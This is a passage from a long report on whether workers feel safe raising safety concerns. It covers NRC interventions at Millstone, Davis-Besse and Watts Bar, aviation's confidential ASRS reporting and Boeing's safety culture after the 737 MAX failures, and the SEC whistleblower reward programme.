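NRC inspectors find out whether workers are afraid to raise concerns mostly by asking them. The current instructions, in the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), tell inspectors to interview mainly non-supervisory staff from several departments and with different amounts of experience. Focus groups contain only people at the same level, so nobody has to speak in front of their boss. Suggested questions include whether workers trust the concerns programme to keep their names confidential, and how managers react when a safety concern threatens the schedule.

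Inspectors also check whether workers are staying silent for reasons unrelated to retaliation. Like the busy hospital nurses, workers may stop reporting problems because they already do too much overtime and a new problem would add to it, or because managers never fixed the last problem they reported.

The NRC also tracks "allegations", which are concerns that people bring directly to the agency. It treats a plant's count as a warning sign if it jumps to double the industry average, or stays above three times the average for two years. The hotline researchers considered a high number of reports a sign of health, but they were counting internal reports, and a worker who goes to the NRC may have given up on the internal channel. Like any count of reports, this one can mislead, because a plant where everyone is too frightened to contact the NRC would have no allegations.

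### Millstone: closing the plant until people could speak

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which owned the three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In 1992 he found that workers refuelling Unit 1 routinely moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although the plant's safety case allowed for only about a third in a normal refuelling. If the pool's cooling had failed, there would have been far more heat to remove than the safety case assumed. He argued with his managers for many months, then took the matter to the NRC. In March 1996 *Time* magazine ran a cover story about the harassment of Millstone employees who raised safety concerns.

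Others at Millstone besides Galatis raised concerns. The NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from Millstone, among the most from any nuclear plant. In one case, an engineer whom the NRC's files don't name went to the company's concerns programme and to the NRC after a manager did not answer a suggestion that an independent team review the dispute. Millstone therefore already had an internal channel, and section 211 and the NRC's own rule already forbade retaliation.

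Those protections had not kept the plant safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that the owner, an outside contractor and NRC inspectors each investigated and concluded that defects had accumulated because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. NEAC, a Connecticut advisory council, criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond promptly to employees' concerns.

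By early 1996 the company had shut down all three reactors to deal with technical problems, and that June the NRC decided that none could restart without its approval. In August it ordered independent checks on the company's repairs to the plant's design. In a review on 24 October, the NRC (1996) blamed the continuing trouble over employee concerns mainly on the work environment and management failures. It issued a second order that day, requiring the company to submit a plan before restarting any reactor. The plan had to set out how the company would resolve the safety issues its employees had raised and make sure that they could raise more without fear. The company also had to pay an independent organisation to oversee the plan.

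The NRC set detailed terms for the overseers:

- They had to audit the company's handling of concerns and its investigations of discrimination complaints, follow up on repairs, and survey employees.
- None of them could have worked directly on Millstone before, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications and their plan.
- They reported to the company and the NRC in parallel, so managers could not hold back bad news.
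- Their work had no fixed end date. It would continue until the company showed, through its performance, that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC agreed. Starting in May 1997, the consultants, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant to discuss progress, according to an NRC briefing.

In May 1998 the commissioners accepted that the concerns programme and the working environment had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, on condition that the consultants stayed (NRC, 1999). The company then had to show that the improvement would last without them. In January 1999 Commissioner Nils Diaz reviewed the seven months after that decision and agreed with NRC staff that the company had sustained a safety conscious work environment with minimal involvement from the consultants (Diaz,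 1999, *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*). The NRC lifted the order early that year, though both the consultants and its own inspectors kept checking. Unit 2 restarted that May, but Unit 1 never restarted.

This is the best example in the industry of a regulator changing how a company treats people who raise concerns. The company seems to have changed because of the closure. The NRC also imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, but the owner nearly went bankrupt because it had to pay for repairs while the idle reactors earned nothing. The size of the penalty mattered, as it did with state laws against retaliation.

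The effect of the oversight itself is harder to determine. The company was repairing the plant and trying to survive financially during the same months, and either could have made managers more willing to listen. Employees also had a reason to answer the surveys favourably, because they knew that the restart, and perhaps their jobs, depended on persuading the NRC that they weren't afraid.

### Davis-Besse: a danger that people had reported

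On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through the lid until only a thin stainless steel lining held back the water. The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years, according to EHS Today. Section 211, the NRC's rule and the 1996 policy were in force throughout.

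Much of the evidence at Davis-Besse was visible, unlike at Millstone, where the NRC had concluded that fear kept problems hidden. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of working notes, records that a senior inspector based at the plant had seen an internal report about boric acid on the reactor lid. The notes also list problem reports from 1996 and 1998 that the NRC apparently did not follow up. GAO (2004) reproduced an image showing rust and boric acid on the lid, which the resident inspector was shown during refuelling in 2000.

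People misjudged what they saw. In 1993 the industry had considered whether a leak could badly corrode a reactor lid and concluded that this was unlikely, because somebody would notice the leak first. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Its task force later concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's findings, says that the NRC, the owner and the industry had failed to learn from relevant experience elsewhere, and that the NRC had failed to use information it already had. The owner had also failed to make sure that safety issues would "receive appropriate attention", which is almost exactly what the IAEA's 1991 definition of safety culture requires.

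A rough calculation shows why more reporting would have helped so little. If workers report 90% of hazards, but managers and inspectors recognise the importance of only a third of those reports, then 30% of hazards get proper attention (0.9 × 1/3). Persuading workers to report every hazard would raise this to only 33%, while doubling the share of reports that managers and inspectors recognise as important would raise it to 60%. The NRC had good reason to work on workers' willingness to report at Millstone, but the larger problem at Davis-Besse was that managers and inspectors did not understand the importance of the reports they had.

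The NRC changed its inspections after the Davis-Besse accident. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From 2003 inspectors paid closer attention to plants' own problem reports and to problems that had lingered for years, and in 2006 the agency added safety culture to its routine oversight. Davis-Besse's owner went through 20 independent assessments, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the accident.

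### Watts Bar: finding the fear before an accident

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. In late 2015 the NRC began examining whether the plant's control room operators felt free to raise concerns. On 4 January 2016 somebody also complained to TVA's inspector general about a "chilled/hostile" environment among the operators. The inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017).

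In its letter to TVA of 23 March 2016, the NRC concluded from allegations, inspections and staff interviews that operators believed they could not use every channel without fear of retaliation. The NRC (2016) added that people outside the control room may have had undue influence over some licensed operators, which is a safety problem because those operators are responsible for running the reactor. But the agency had found no serious safety violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017). It acted solely because of the operators' fear, which it had not managed to do at Millstone until the reactors were already shut down.

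TVA had 30 days to produce a plan and replied on 22 April. It eventually listed 51 corrective actions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, citing the inspector general, pointed out that none of them concerned TVA's upper management. The inspector general suggested that this omission might help explain why chilled workplaces had kept recurring at TVA for a decade. The criticism is serious because operators are unlikely to trust a plan that doesn't require the people they fear to change.

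NRC inspectors returned that September to interview staff, and after mediation in June 2017 the agency issued an order that required TVA to take many further actions. TVA was still reporting on its progress at a public meeting in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. The NRC had identified the problem in a few months, but TVA was still working on it two and a half years later. Nobody can say whether the intervention prevented an accident, since there was no known defect to begin with.

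### Do plants with better cultures run more safely?

Three plants are a small sample, and all three are famous because something went wrong. Comparing many plants would be more informative, and Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) did this for US nuclear power in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, so they were well placed to study both culture and performance.

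Even a strong correlation between safety culture and plant performance, measured at the same time, would not show what caused it. Staff may rate the culture highly because their plant has just had a smooth year, and a rich owner can afford both new equipment and patient managers. Measuring culture first and performance later would address the first problem but not the second. Comparing plants before and after the NRC intervened would be better, but the NRC intervenes where things are worst, so some improvement would probably happen even without it.

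Research reviews written for the NRC are cautious too. One NRC review found more evidence that safety culture improves safety in chemical plants than in nuclear plants, and said that regulators' role in fostering it "remains unclear". Another, by the national laboratory PNNL, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain their safety cultures. The NRC has therefore spent decades encouraging something whose causes it doesn't fully understand. That is a reason to measure the effects of its efforts carefully, though not to abandon them.

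### Less inspection since 2026

The NRC is now inspecting reactors less. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required it to find improvements to its inspections, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) set out the NRC staff's response, which was to cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The staff argued that plants had become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved.

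One proposal from NRC staff was to abolish the team inspections that included interviews with workers about raising concerns, and to leave the work to inspectors based at each plant. Every two years, a team of four had visited each plant to conduct these interviews and examine how the plant found and fixed its problems. The NRC used this kind of inspection to follow up at Watts Bar in 2016. The staff noted that in ten years the visiting teams had made none of the 12 more serious findings in this area.

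Commissioner Bradley Crowell objected in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that counting serious findings missed the purpose of these visits, which was to check that a company could catch its own problems before they became serious. He wanted people from outside the site to do the checking. He also recalled a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running.

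In March 2026 the commissioners compromised. They kept the team, but halved it to two people, sent it every three years and limited it to reviewing the company's system for logging and fixing problems. Obadina and Siwy budgeted 105 to 121 hours for each visit in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. By September the NRC had reduced this to between 64 and 81 hours, enough for one week. Confirming that a plant has a safety conscious work environment is still an official aim of inspection, but a detailed review is now optional (inspectors "may" do one each year). Inspectors can still ask for a special inspection if they hear that workers are afraid to raise concerns, but there is a risk that fewer inspectors will be asking workers about this.

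The NRC also records fewer problems in its inspection reports. Inspectors already left out minor shortcomings, and new rules now exclude more of them. The rules took effect on 18 May, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Under the staff's proposal, a problem that might make the plant less reliable in future, but has not yet affected it, generally counts as minor. The company must still fix it, but the public won't read about it, and Crowell warned that some problems would now appear only in the company's own records. Safety therefore depends more on whether workers are willing to log problems and managers are willing to fix them. It also depends on inspectors recognising which problems are minor, and at Davis-Besse NRC staff had not thought the build-up of boric acid was a safety issue.

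One change may encourage honesty. A problem of low to moderate importance no longer counts towards the score that can bring extra oversight if the company finds it itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). This applies the idea of a just culture to a whole company, and gives managers a reason to welcome bad news from their staff if they hear it before an inspector finds the problem.

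Dissent inside the NRC also matters, because its own staff can misjudge a danger. One staff member formally opposed the new screening rules before the commissioners voted. That same month, the agency revised its programme for such disagreements to handle them faster, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A faster process might encourage staff to use it, or it might mean their objections are considered less carefully.

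Section 211 still bans retaliation, and only Congress can change that. But Millstone had the same ban and a concerns programme, and managers took employees' fears seriously only when the NRC would not let them restart the reactors. The NRC still has that power. To use it before an accident, as it tried to do at Watts Bar, it needs inspectors who talk to workers often enough to notice when they stop raising concerns, and who understand what those workers tell them. NRC staff plan to review the effects of the cuts by December 2028. Because the cuts apply to every plant at once, there will be no unaffected plants for comparison, and a fall in recorded problems will prove very little.

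## Aviation: confidential error reports and the failures at Boeing

The NRC asks nuclear workers whether they are afraid to raise concerns. In the 1970s, American aviation officials tried to remove that fear for pilots and others who admit mistakes, by promising to hide their identities and waive most penalties. People now send in thousands of reports a month. If this approach works, an industry might not need a law against retaliation. Boeing is a good test of that idea because it already had its own confidential channels when one of its employees pressed a colleague to approve an aircraft that did not meet the rules.

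### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing such warnings to pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

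The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. But the FAA fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that people would not trust it with their mistakes, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it asked NASA, which employs aviation researchers and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, while the FAA helps pay for it and grants the immunity.

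### How a report becomes an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation describes an incident online or on paper. Her name and address go on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced aviation staff, read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send out an alert.
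3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify her and returns the strip, which she keeps as proof that she filed a report.
5. Staff check the anonymous version, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

Alerts go to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport or an FAA office. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but many fixes are cheap and uncontroversial. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near a navigation beacon.

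The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule after she files a report, but it waives the fine or suspension if she broke the rule inadvertently, had no violations in the previous five years and can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows she is unqualified or incompetent. NASA notes that air traffic controllers have a separate programme. The terms for pilots follow the principle of a just culture, but they restrain only the FAA. A reporter's main protection against her employer is secrecy, which fails if somebody can guess who wrote the report.

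### Why more reports need not mean fewer accidents

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, 69% of them from pilots and only 3% from mechanics.

These numbers are a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. When they recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But NASA was comparing 2023 with 2020, and the final 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly lower than the total for 2019.

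The immunity also affects the number of reports, since a pilot who fears a fine has a reason to file one even if nobody could learn anything from her mistake. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

Accident counts do not depend on willingness to report, but they cannot isolate the effect of ASRS either. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 551 airliner accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with about 12 fatal accidents a year. Because fatal accidents are so few, and aircraft and training improved over the same decades, nobody can tell how many ASRS prevented. NASA calls the number "unknowable". The best evidence that ASRS helps is the specific hazards people have fixed because of it, and its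 contribution to rules such as the 1981 ban on distracting airline crews during critical stages of a flight.

### Denmark loses confidentiality and restores it

Denmark's experience gives better evidence that confidentiality affects whether people report. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. By 1998 the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The number of incidents is unlikely to have halved in two years, so most of the drop was probably due to people not reporting them.

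In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a system that requires pilots and controllers to report incidents but bars the state from prosecuting them on the basis of their reports. The system took effect that August and made it an offence to disclose a report, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Two years later, Denmark told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that there had been "a clear improvement in reporting". Dekker and Laursen wrote that every system that had become confidential had received far more reports. Their sources included an account by an incident investigator at Denmark's air traffic control company.

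Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment at the same time, so we cannot tell which change contributed most to its improvement. A Dutch case suggests that the threat of punishment can discourage reporting even when nobody is punished. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing a tug pull a jumbo jet across the runway. The authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court assigned them some blame but imposed no penalty. Incident reports then apparently fell by half, according to Moxon, who was reporting the views of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency.

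### Boeing and the employees who work for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA relies on Boeing's own staff for part of its safety work, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). More than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They must act independently of Boeing, although Boeing pays them.

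After the crashes, critics in Congress said managers had unduly pressured these employees to approve work, according to Fortune (2024). The FAA (2020) made a similar allegation about Boeing's South Carolina plant and proposed fines of $1.25 million. ASRS was not designed for complaints like these, because the employees were not reporting their own mistakes and their managers were the ones who would have to change their behaviour.

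In 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. It required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a structured way to find hazards and track what the company does about them. It also required a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected only small benefits from such a system.

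The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene independent experts to review safety culture at manufacturers with these delegated powers. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. One of its members was Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer whose sister died in one of the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

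By then Boeing had made many changes. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about safety and quality. It later separated the management of unit members from the teams whose designs they assessed. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to help unit members with work-related concerns.

### What the expert panel found

The panel, which included FAA staff, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also interviewed over 250 people, from assembly workers to a board member, for at least an hour each. Its conclusions appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

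The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of Boeing on safety culture. Leaders spoke of a "safety journey", but many employees did not know what the safety culture programme was for, and staff in every kind of job doubted that the new initiatives would last. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, which gave them only a modest financial reason to put safety first.

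Employees had practical reasons to fear retaliation. Boeing could ask a manager to investigate a report from his own team even though he also decided the team's pay, promotions and discipline. The panel thought that reorganising the unit members had reduced the risk, but that managers could still punish them through their salaries or layoff rankings. Some unit members said their bosses had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked.

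Many employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. They also found Boeing's reporting systems confusing and preferred to take concerns to their managers, which supports the view that people confide in those they know. But the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these concerns, and Boeing did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports.

Boeing had detailed procedures for judging whether product decisions were safe but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety, so managers could set production targets or cut experienced staff without a formal safety check.

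The panel relied mainly on interviews and other qualitative evidence, so it showed that employees feared retaliation but not how many. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak but that there was "more work to do". The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

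### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, the plug filling an unused exit (a "door plug") blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries.

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and somebody closed it without refitting four bolts. Nobody created the record that would have prompted an inspection. No one with experience of opening or closing these plugs was on duty at the time, and no employee admitted to knowing who had opened this one.

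The missing bolts were a mistake, so a confidential reporting system might have helped if a worker had noticed and reported it. But the factory had struggled with the same procedure for at least ten years, and Boeing's corrections, which the FAA had accepted, did not work. As at Davis-Besse, the people responsible already had plenty of warning. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that weak FAA enforcement had contributed.

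### What the rise in Speak Up reports means

Reports to Speak Up had already doubled in a year before the door plug failed, according to Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023). In the first two months of 2024, employees submitted more than six times as many reports as in the same months of 2023. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) attributed this increase to the company's efforts to encourage reporting.

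Reports in 2024 were 3.2 times the 2023 total, and by 2025 they had nearly quadrupled from 2023, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). If the 2023 reports were spread evenly over the year, the rate for the last ten months of 2024 was at most about 2.6 times the 2023 rate. The initial surge therefore faded, but reporting stayed well above its 2023 level.

Boeing sees the rise in reports as a sign of growing trust. It has dealt with some of the panel's complaints by no longer assigning a report to the employee's direct manager and by letting employees track their reports. But a frightening accident, closer attention to quality and a campaign to encourage reporting could all have increased the number of reports without making employees less afraid to report problems.

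Boeing's survey of its unit members is more informative because it included direct questions about pressure. An outside company ran it under FAA oversight. The share who felt that somebody had interfered with their work in the previous year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. About a third of those who received the 2024 survey did not answer, and they may have been the most fearful or just the busiest. The 8.9% in 2024 represents more than 50 respondents, any of whom might have been deciding whether an aircraft was safe.

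Unannounced inspections could provide a measure of safety that does not depend on employees' honesty. Boeing carried out 475 no-notice audits of its products at five commercial aircraft sites in 2025, according to its *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). If the audits found fewer defects over time while the number of employee reports stayed high, that would be much better evidence of improved safety than the reports alone.

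### An aircraft that had to leave on time

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of quality failures at the Renton factory and at a supplier's plant in Kansas. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the unit member had determined did not comply with the rules, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. When the violations occurred, Speak Up and the ombudsperson already existed, and the expert panel was midway through its review. Boeing said it was still working to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

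The $3.1 million fine was the largest the law allowed. Boeing paid it in January 2026, but the public did not learn of this until September, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He has a point, because Boeing's revenue in 2025 was $89.5 billion, or about $3.1 million every 18 minutes.

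The FAA had a stronger sanction, as the NRC did at Millstone. After the door plug failed, it limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025. A production cap reduces the incentive to rush and press inspectors for a signature, because once the company reaches the limit, finishing aircraft faster doesn't bring in more money.

In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA relaxed its supervision by restoring Boeing's authority to certify new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* had recommended another independent review of Boeing's culture, this time to guide the company's new safety management system. The Transportation Department's inspector general is also examining how the FAA oversees Boeing,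 other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

### Honest mistakes and management choices

Confidential error reporting works best when nobody wanted the mistake to happen. United did not want its crew to fly too low, and Los Angeles airport did not want pilots to taxi onto closed pavement. The people in charge lacked information and had good reason to use it once they got it.

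When a hazard comes from a decision about cost or schedule, the people in charge may already know about it. The managers in the example of the ten employees did, so an anonymous note would make them reconsider only if it raised the chance that outsiders would find out and penalize them.

ASRS sends information outside the company, but it removes the details a regulator would need to identify the aircraft and prove who pressured whom to approve it. Removing them is sensible when the aim is to warn other pilots about a confusing chart, though it makes the reports much less useful when the FAA needs to stop a particular delivery or punish the company responsible.

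Immunity would not help unit members much either. If a unit member gives in and signs for an aircraft she knows is unfit, she has broken the rules deliberately, so a waiver like the one in ASRS would not cover her and she would have good reason to keep quiet. If she refuses to sign, she has made no mistake and needs no immunity from the regulator. She needs protection from her employer, and a ban on retaliation at least gives her a claim if Boeing punishes her. Because the punishment may be as subtle as a duller assignment, it would also help to take decisions about her pay and career away from anyone responsible for delivering aircraft on time.

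A pilot who misses a radio call because she is exhausted has made an honest mistake, but her airline may have caused it by scheduling too little time for rest. ASRS has collected many reports of fatigue, and NASA says the data has supported the FAA's work on the problem. Hundreds of anonymous reports can show a regulator that a practice is dangerous across the industry, even if no single report could prove a case against one airline. But collecting that many reports takes time, and an inspector facing a deadline to approve an aircraft cannot wait for them.

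She may not be able to rely on the regulator either. FAA staff told the expert panel about cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting them. An employee who objected to such an agreement would have to go outside both Boeing and the FAA, perhaps to an inspector general or to Congress. Even if they promised her confidentiality, it would be little help if her employer worked out who had complained.

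## Finance: whether outside rewards weaken reporting inside firms

Someone who reports a securities fraud can become rich, whereas an engineer who reports her managers to the aviation authorities usually earns nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has awarded whistleblowers over $2 billion since Congress created its reward programme in 2010, according to Silver Law Group (2026), a firm that represents some of them. While the SEC was writing the rules, business groups warned that employees would skip the company hotline and report directly to the SEC for the money. If they were right, rewards expose some frauds but weaken the internal channels that AIWI wants companies to build.

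### How the programme works

The SEC pays an award to a whistleblower who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with penalties from offenders. Employees, investors and outside analysts can all claim awards. A client of Silver Law Group helped investigators for several years and received $19.95 million for exposing an alleged manipulation scheme that ended in a settlement of more than $75 million.

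If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes that she should get the full 30%. She would therefore normally receive $3 million from a case that brings in $10 million. In bigger cases the SEC considers how important her information was and how much she helped. It can also pay her less if she waited too long, took part in the misconduct or interfered with her company's reporting system. In the year to September 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct, but none for interference.

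Whistleblowers who want to remain anonymous must have a lawyer submit the tip and deal with the SEC. The SEC has to learn a whistleblower's name before paying an award, but it does not publish the name.

The SEC also bars companies from stopping people from contacting it. Its first case under this rule, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering contractor that had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had silenced, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

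The SEC's rules don't require employees to report internally first, but they give them reasons to. Using the company's own reporting system can raise the award. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she told her employer, so she doesn't lose her place to someone who reports in the meantime. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she can get credit for those too.

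The law on retaliation, by contrast, gives employees a reason to report outside the firm. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation, which offers double back pay, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Trevor Murray did against UBS. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her to contact the SEC before she tells her employer, or at the same time.

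### Smaller awards and fewer cases

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the year to September 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). It paid more than in 2025 but much less than in 2023. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

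| Year to September | Total awards | People | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million | 784 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. By August 2026, three whistleblowers had won nearly 90% of that year's total, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer and campaigner, told Wang that small awards would not attract senior executives, who have the most to lose by speaking up.

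Awards may soon shrink further. The SEC obtained orders for only $1.095 billion in the latest year, and SEC (2026) figures show that a separate case had already satisfied $235 million of that. If the SEC collected the remaining $860 million and every case had started with a whistleblower, awards would total $86 million to $258 million, but many cases start in other ways. Awards from other agencies' cases could add to this, but a programme that pays a share of penalties cannot keep making large awards for long if the regulator imposes few penalties.

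The number of tips is a poor measure of how much useful information the SEC receives. About 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in 2025 came from just two people. In the same year it granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about one in seven succeeded. Whistleblower lawyers say that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The annual total has not surged yet, but if it does, investigators may grow more sceptical, as the prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment did when fewer reports were true. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and barred five in 2025. That rule does little to prevent bad tips from people who never claim an award.

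### Do rewards drain internal channels?

Companies can reasonably complain when employees bypass them, since managers usually know the business better than a regulator and can correct an honest accounting error within days. But according to a figure AIWI cites, about three-quarters of employees who won whistleblower awards had raised the matter internally first. This disproves the crudest version of the fear, that most winners are bounty hunters who never gave their employer a chance.

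The survey's finding that 75% of award winners reported internally first does not show that internal reporting has held up. Suppose that 100 employees notice fraud and, without rewards, 50 of them tell their company. With rewards, only 30 do. Half of those 30 get no answer and go on to the SEC, and five other employees go straight there. Of the 20 people who reach the SEC, 15 (75%) reported internally first, yet internal reports have fallen by 40%. To detect that fall, researchers would need to know how many employees never told their company, which a survey of winners does not measure.

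The fall in accounting reports on company hotlines after 2010 could have happened without employees taking their reports elsewhere, though it looks more worrying because the SEC pays for tips about accounting fraud. If the programme reduced accounting fraud by 17% and employees remained just as willing to use the hotline, accounting reports would also fall by 17%. The period also followed a financial crisis, when the temptation to manipulate accounts and staff's attention to them may both have been unusual.

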